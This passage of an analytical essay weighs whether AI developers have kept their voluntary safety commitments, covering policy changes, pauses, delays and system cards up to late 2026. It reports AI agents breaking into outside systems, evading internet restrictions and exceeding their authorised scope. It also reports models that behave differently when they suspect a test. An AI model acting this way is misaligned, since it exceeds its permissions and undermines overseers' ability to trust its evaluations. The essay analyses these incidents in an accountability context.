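Mowshowitz and Karnofsky also disagree about whether the Roadmap can replace the old threat of a pause. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and that the Roadmap keeps this. Mowshowitz doubts that embarrassment is enough. There is a little evidence for Karnofsky's view. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal system at least as good at finding holes in the filters against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty together. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap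 Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and reaching this goal early is weak evidence of what it will do when a goal would delay a product.

Karnofsky's defence of the change as a normal revision is weaker. He says Anthropic always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fits the versions from October 2024 onwards, but the 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency, and ordinary commercial competition is not one. He does accept that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

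Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will pause for long on its own because of a policy like this, and Mowshowitz gives such promises roughly as little weight. They mainly disagree over whether Anthropic should lose people's trust for having made one.

Anthropic openly withdrew the promise in Version 3.0. It gave its reasons and said that no model had yet required it to stop, and it deserves credit for that candour. But it withdrew the promise when its leaders thought it might soon force them to stop, so the record gives no reason to think they would have kept it. Anthropic can still choose to hold back, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

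### Competitor clauses at other developers

OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic gave up its pledge. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if safeguards kept the risk at "high" or below, and could deploy it only at "medium" or below. In April 2025 it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's current position, at least on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them.

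Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it recast those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that its own use of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Anthropic made a very similar change a year later.

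In its framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" level, but it built an exception into the definition of that level. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model may not count if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. Meta could then continue development without breaking its promise as written, though that would do little to reassure the public.

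OpenAI and Google DeepMind each openly withdrew part of a promise by publishing their changes. Each company had said what it would do if a model was too dangerous, and now says that its response may depend on its competitors.

The case for such clauses is reasonable, since withholding a dangerous model may protect nobody if a similar one is already freely available. But the argument fails when two models together do more harm than one, for example because they have different weaknesses or reach different users. The clauses also give every developer a reason to watch for the least careful company and adjust to it. OpenAI limits this problem by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but safeguards can be stronger than very weak ones and still be inadequate.

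All four companies had also made the Seoul promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate, and that promise contains no exception for competition. Anthropic did not mention Seoul when it announced version 3.0. A developer could try to reconcile its current framework with that promise by defining an intolerable risk as one that goes well beyond what its rivals already pose. Few readers in May 2024 would have expected that definition, so it would be a reinterpretation. A developer that went ahead with a model it admitted was above its own threshold would be breaking the Seoul promise, whatever its current framework allowed.

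### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Anthropic's critics also raise an older grievance. In the company's early years, many people came to believe that it would build models good enough for safety research without pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities or speeding up the race. By 2026 its Claude models were among the most capable in the world, and some of those people felt deceived.

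There is little written evidence that Anthropic promised never to release the best model. In a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not wish to speed up progress, but this concerned publishing research, not releasing models. Mowshowitz says that other assurances came in conversations, "with various wordings and degrees of commitment attached". He concedes that Anthropic may not strictly have promised anything, and that the claim may have grown as people repeated it. But he argues that Anthropic should have known that people were relying on this understanding when choosing jobs and deciding whether to support the company, and that it did nothing to correct them.

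An assurance counts as a voluntary commitment only if the company made it publicly, in words definite enough for an outsider to tell whether it has been kept. Anthropic's assurances about the frontier meet neither condition. "Advancing the frontier" might mean releasing a model slightly better than a rival's, publishing a new training method, or making the whole field move faster, and Anthropic could have done any of these without the others. The outcome is therefore "impossible to check", and it would be unfair to list it as a broken promise.

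It still bears on trust, because a company that knowingly benefits from a false impression is behaving badly even if it never stated it. Whether Anthropic did so depends on what its leaders knew, which is unclear from the public record. They have since been more direct. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a company can set an example for others more effectively when it is in the lead, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

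The Responsible Scaling Policy is a much clearer case. Anthropic published it, used the word "commit" and described the conditions in detail. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him that, whatever anyone had vaguely promised about capabilities, the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what Anthropic told the British government. Anthropic did make the promise, although it reserved the right to revise the policy.

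### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. *Fortune*'s Jeremy Kahn reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

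The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI based it on the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its capacity later grew tenfold, the promised fifth would shrink to 2% of the total. OpenAI reportedly failed to deliver during the first year or so. The pledge was hard to keep mainly in that period, because chips were scarce and product teams could not use the chips that the team was using.

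If Kahn's sources are right, the fairest description is that OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%, and it could have meant to provide most of it towards the end of the four years, which run until July 2027. It also moved some of the team's work to other groups, and computing power used there might count because the pledge was to the research problem, not the team. But OpenAI has not published figures to support any of these defences, though it could easily have done so by saying how much computing power the work had received.

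### Military use

Several developers once banned military uses of their AI, and most have since relaxed those bans. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then removed the phrase in a rewrite that it presented as making the policy clearer. After the news site The Intercept noticed the deletion, OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as improving cybersecurity. It kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons. OpenAI was hardly open about withdrawing the broader ban, since it explained the change only after journalists asked.

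Meta's rules for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google published a list in 2018 of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. It dropped the list in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development and that global competition was growing. Both companies gave public reasons, so their changes count as "openly withdrawn".

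These bans were different kinds of promise. A usage policy sets out what customers may do, and most readers would expect a company to update it. Google's list covered what Google itself would refuse to do, so dropping it was a more serious reversal. There are respectable arguments for all of these changes. A blanket ban also excludes defensive work, and a company may sincerely decide that it should help an elected government protect the country. But the changes also let the companies pursue valuable contracts, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decisions.

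Anthropic had also loosened its rules in 2024 so that selected government agencies could use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept limits on weapons and domestic surveillance. *Anthropic отказалась от жестких самоограничений в сфере безопасности* (2026), published by the Russian-language news site The Insider, reports that in February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow its models in all military operations, including autonomous weapons systems. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract, but it refused to relax its limits on autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

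Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment during the dispute, but the timing is weak evidence that the company was giving way to the Pentagon. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and ending the commitment would not have given Hegseth what he was asking for.

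## When have developers held back at a cost to themselves?

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is one of the more favourable cases in the record, in which developers gave up money, time or a lead over their rivals for the sake of safety. No law required these decisions. Most did not fulfil a specific earlier promise either, so they are better evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss than that it keeps its word. A company that stops after an embarrassing accident may mainly be protecting its reputation, but that explanation is less likely when nothing has gone wrong yet.

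### Early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it was not yet selling its models. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the worry "highly reasonable" because OpenAI did not know what the model could do.

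Anthropic may have given up more in 2022. It says in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November and became widely known. Anthropic released Claude the following March, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that only users Anthropic had approved could use the first version. Nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have been as successful as ChatGPT. Anthropic also published its account after ChatGPT came out, and a small company may have had ordinary reasons to wait.

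A shorter delay, in February 2025, is a clearer case of keeping a promise. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was almost ready for release, rivals were preparing their own, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, but the company's policy at the time required it to find out whether the model was too dangerous before releasing it, and it did so when waiting was inconvenient.

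### Withholding Claude Mythos

Developers held back far more often in 2026.

| Episode | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview | Its own tests | Nine weeks from the announcement; four months by Amodei's count | The restricted access and some of the model's abilities |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Government pressure | From February; relations were improving by late April | The dispute and the lawsuit |
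| OpenAI pauses some training in August | A break-in by its agents | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses more work in September | Further incidents | OpenAI gave no end date | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | A successor was out by late November | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Very little |
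| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | A statement in its share prospectus |

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. It gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to a timeline by The Next Web, on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

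Amodei counts the delay from February, when Anthropic first had a model of this class. He wrote on X that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). That four-month count probably overstates the sacrifice, since any new model needs some weeks of testing and preparation. The clearest delay is the nine weeks between the announcement and the general release, which is still a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

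Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit access. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside agent software, and its service was having outages. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to signal "most powerful". Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggests that the decision could benefit a company preparing to sell shares. The danger could still be real, but if these reasons applied, Anthropic would have given up less by limiting access than if it had spare computing power and no need to attract investors.

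Outsiders could partly check the danger. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word for it, but pointed out that the company had demonstrated numerous bugs and that the large technology firms working with it would quickly have exposed a bluff. But R&D World quotes the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who noted that Anthropic had not reported how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic also had not compared the model with existing bug-finding tools.

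The restriction was imperfect. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #165* that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to the model. The head start it gave defenders was also short. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Not every halt in 2026 was voluntary. On 12 June the White House imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that officials had first telephoned Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need for a shutdown. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei was right, since Fable had only found weaknesses that older models could easily identify. Whether or not the shutdown was needed, the week or more that the models spent offline is not evidence of restraint by Anthropic.

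### The price of refusing the Pentagon

The $200 million contract was the smaller part of what Anthropic risked in February. The whole contract was worth about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The US government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from systems across the government. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court as retaliation for protected speech, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #159*.

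This is the best-documented sacrifice in the record, because the dispute produced official orders and court filings, and the other side was hostile and had strong reason to contradict Anthropic's account. Anthropic's leaders could not have known how the dispute would end. Amodei later wrote that the company's stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

Some of the losses proved temporary. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* cites an Axios report that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. By late April relations with the White House were improving, partly because officials were interested in Mythos. But we should judge the decision by the risks Anthropic faced in February, not by how it turned out. The decision is evidence that Anthropic will lose a customer to keep a limit on how people use its models. It doesn't test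 whether the company would hold back a model that rivals are about to match, and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to do that in the same month.

### Pauses after incidents

In June 2026, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither company offered to stop on its own. By the end of August, both had paused some training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

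OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare the latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its Astra model on 3 September, so the pause can't have delayed the release for long.

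OpenAI's second pause was broader. In late September it stopped all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models had tools such as web access, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

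OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This was a real sacrifice, since the product was finished or nearly finished. OpenAI had promised in Seoul to hold back a model if it could not adequately limit the risks, although the public reports do not show whether that promise affected the decision. Customers soon had a replacement, as OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving, which Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. The length of the gap matters less than whether 6.2 stays within its limits better than 6.1 did.

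Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that for several weeks the company had stopped training some unreleased models on the tasks it considered riskier. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company stopped developing new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The engineers could return only when their teams had met specified security criteria. They were just under 3% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September.

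Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos the same week. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said these would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. If the old filters had mostly been stopping harmless questions, this simply made the product better. But Anthropic was loosening restrictions that customers disliked while pausing research they never see.

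These pauses are weaker evidence of institutional reliability than the decision to withhold Mythos. Both companies had just suffered public failures and needed to reassure lawmakers, customers and prospective investors, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have paused. The pauses do show that a developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks, which developers could otherwise have denied.

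### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it.

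Anthropic said it was using the time to move more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It said it had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The Russian magazine Profile reported that Amodei conceded in a footnote that smaller-scale work would continue and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

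He also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. The rule is a small experiment in slowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

The technology blog Tech Trenches states the sceptical view well. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and Anthropic decides when its own security is good enough. Meanwhile it kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in the S-1 prospectus it filed on 26 October, so the delay was not news.

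The prospectus supports the last point. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. But the disclosure's appearance in a prospectus also makes the delay more believable, since a company can face legal penalties for false statements there. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that a delay of some kind really happened. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before investors bought the shares, rather than saving it as good news for after the listing.

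The prospectus is less useful for judging how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expected a large loss. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real sacrifices for safety in the document, and that, apart from embedded evaluators, it would leave pacing to an industry-wide agreement.

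Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, which is a better guide to the cost. At its third-quarter sales of $16.8 billion, such models would earn roughly $6 billion in six weeks. The delay will cost Anthropic only a fraction of that, because customers can keep buying its existing models. Even a tenth would be $600 million, a lot to give up, though a company that held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June can afford it. The products Anthropic launched in the autumn are little evidence either way, because a delay to pretraining affects models that would come out months later.

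Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day the essay came out, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is hard to interpret because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Still, it is some evidence against Karnofsky's fear that a lone pause would help rivals raise money at Anthropic's expense.

It is unverified whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. A company whose training run is late for technical reasons could describe the delay as caution, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness as evidence. The prospectus makes outright invention unlikely, but it does not show how much of the delay was due to safety.

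This problem is fairly easy to solve. Before a delay begins, a developer could give an embedded evaluator its planned start date and the conditions for resuming, and the evaluator could later report whether the developer had met them. To check the 14-day rule, the evaluator could examine a log of the research jobs that used the new model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches found no commitment in his essay to have anyone check the 14 days or publish a log.

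### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei treats these sacrifices as support for a strategy he calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, he argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible practices are possible. Good practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and favourable press, so rivals copy them to compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become "much more interested" in it. He argues that the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, which gives Anthropic a reason to build the most capable models. He concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

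In October, Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said were costly to Anthropic and good for safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in an exchange Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four of the decisions involved giving up sales: delaying Mythos, refusing the Pentagon's terms, filtering biology questions strictly, and declining to serve companies under Chinese control. The others were mostly public advocacy and detailed reports, along with a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's own list of nine included Anthropic's spending on computing power, its use of Claude to speed up AI research, and its withdrawn pause commitment. Amodei regarded the spending and the research as ordinary business, defended withdrawing the commitment as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have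 handled three other items on Calvin's list better.

But Anthropic's sacrifices, however many, show only that it sometimes accepts losses for the sake of safety. They can't show that the race to the top works, because that strategy depends on other companies following.

Developers have sometimes held back at a cost to themselves. Eleven other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, although METR's original idea and the Seoul promise were partly responsible. Embedded evaluators are a stronger example. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September 2026, OpenAI promptly did the same, and the White House then recommended similar steps. But in his review of the November essay, Mowshowitz finds that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because protecting trade secrets makes that access expensive.

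Several of Amodei's own examples count against the mechanism. He says Anthropic is still, as far as he knows, the only frontier company to refuse sales to businesses under Chinese control. He also says rivals "sometimes sell against us" by advertising looser limits on biology questions, so Anthropic loses customers because of its strict filters. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a contract of its own. Most of the practices that spread did not require a company to turn business away.

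The evidence about recruits is hard to assess because it comes from Amodei's own conversations. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem like a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic's lead also encourages rivals to build more powerful systems faster, which is a bad trade-off if the best safety practices are still inadequate.

Companies can also copy weaker practices. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their competitor clauses within about six months after Anthropic did. Each company had its own reasons, and the order of events does not prove that they copied Anthropic. But if Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt safety frameworks, it may also have made it easier for them to add exceptions.

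## What do developers disclose before and after a release?

Developers decide what to publish about ordinary releases, as they did with their pauses in 2026. The company that wants to sell a new model writes its system card, which is the main public source on the model's dangers.

### What a card has to contain

To judge a release, an outsider needs to know which tests the developer ran, what the results were, which safeguards it added, and who decided that the model was safe enough. For example, a model's score of 60% on a virology test means little unless readers also know how well human experts do, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and what score would have caused concern.

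Leading developers' cards now cover all four points, at least in outline. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, for example, identifies who made the decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement.

Cards are less informative about how developers ran the tests. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies test their main models extensively but often publish too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies they graded adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This matters because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that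 "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", so a reader who can't examine the evaluation has to take the claim on trust.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, going by the date in the version's name. It claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. A governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June, about three months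 after the release.

Google labelled the first version "experimental" and the next "preview", and it wrote in the April card that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The public could already use the model, however, and the White House promise covered public releases. Google's schedule would have made sense if only a few testers had access. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to define deployment as the moment the public gets access. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. In April, it had left the question of the institute's involvement unanswered.

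People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before Google published any of its documentation, so I would class this as a promise kept late. The documentation was respectable by the standards of the time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares how developers report tests for chemical and biological misuse, counts Google's reporting on the model among the most detailed of that spring.

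OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and with no apparent plan to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. It later referred CyberScoop to its safety framework, which focuses on releases that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold, and to its 2023 promise to prioritise safety testing of models more powerful than "the current industry frontier".

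OpenAI's defence is consistent with the wording of the White House commitments, so its handling of GPT-4.1 did not break them, but the case shows how narrow they were. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and businesses were likely to build products on it whether or not it counted as frontier. The exception also doesn't cover Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Nolan and Kahn say its card appeared weeks after its launch.

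xAI has the least excuse for Grok 4, which still had no system card when Nolan (2025) wrote *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* on 17 July 2025. The company could hardly say that its flagship was too weak to need one.

### Cards in late 2026

Since then the leading developers have published much more. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public, although the White House commitment did not require one. OpenAI now writes cards for narrower products, such as the voice models in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists documents even for its small and image-making models, but it gives the date of each card's latest update, so readers can't tell from it whether the cards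 came out on time.

Some developers have improved more than others. In its July 2026 grades for information sharing, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D.

Some cards now include findings that weaken the developer's own case for safety. For its card on Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked inside the model during simulated safety tests and had another model score the results for "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model privately treats a situation as a test and this affects a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models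 grow more capable*, Anthropic had drawn the same conclusion in its 2026 Risk Report, where it wrote that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since nobody outside the company could have measured it. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers most need that estimate, because without it they know to trust the other safety results less but can't tell by how much.

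Dario Amodei conceded in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that although Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger Brittney Ball, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), rightly took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. The same applies to every developer that writes its own card.

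Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information because it could help criminals, and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee, so that outsiders can judge what the public can't see. The argument about criminals is strong, but the commercial one is weaker because, as the critique *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* points out, Meta has disclosed the exact computing time and carbon emissions for every release of its Llama models.

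### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure disclosure across the industry. It scores each company on 100 questions about its main model, from the data and computing power used to build it to how people use it after release. A company earns a point for each question it has publicly answered well enough. Asked how it had acquired its training data, OpenAI cited "diverse datasets" that included public, licensed and user-provided information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this answer a zero, presumably because it could describe almost any developer's data.

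| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected what was already public | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered information on the other six | 41 | 95 |

Most of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Companies could now publish new information in the reports they submitted, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 questions. This benefited the public, but it doesn't show that companies had become more open before the researchers asked.

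The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions, and no company got the point for the new question on overlap between training data and tests. They also added companies that disclose little, including xAI, which scored 14. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic and Mistral did so in 2024 but not in 2025.

These changes probably explain small declines, such as Anthropic's 5 points and Google's 6. OpenAI's 14-point decline and Meta's 29-point decline are harder to attribute to new questions, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. I think disclosure got worse in 2025, but by less than the 17-point fall in the average suggests.

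A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe either. IBM scored 95, but many of its points were for matters such as water use and how it pays the people who label data. Its score is better evidence that a company can answer nearly all these questions and stay in business. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers graded all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

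### Models in use before anyone outside knows

A developer can use a model internally for weeks or months before it publishes a card, as Anthropic did with the first Claude and with Mythos. Anthropic delayed partly out of caution, and withholding a dangerous model is usually better than releasing it. But internal use is also risky. A company can use the model to build a more powerful successor, and a model can break into outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

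Anthropic discloses more about unreleased models than it once did. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how it covers these models and what review Anthropic carries out before using a model internally. The report refers to one model only as "Model 2". But these reports come every three to six months, so a model could be in use inside the company for much of that time before the public reads about it. Anthropic also removes some material from the public version.

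None of this is a firm rule. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its safety framework, and advises OpenAI to assess the risks before its staff use a model widely, "rather than after". I consider this the most serious gap in disclosure, because the most capable models are kept inside the company for their first weeks or months, where customers and outside researchers can't notice problems.

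### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Companies and journalists also judge models by their scores on independent tests, so the organizations that run these tests have disclosure duties too. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which existing models scored less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch did not reveal until around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

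*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by Epoch AI, explains that the funding gave OpenAI ownership of the 300 problems it had commissioned and access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch had not mentioned these terms when it first acknowledged the funding. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the matter to wide attention in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the post's claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

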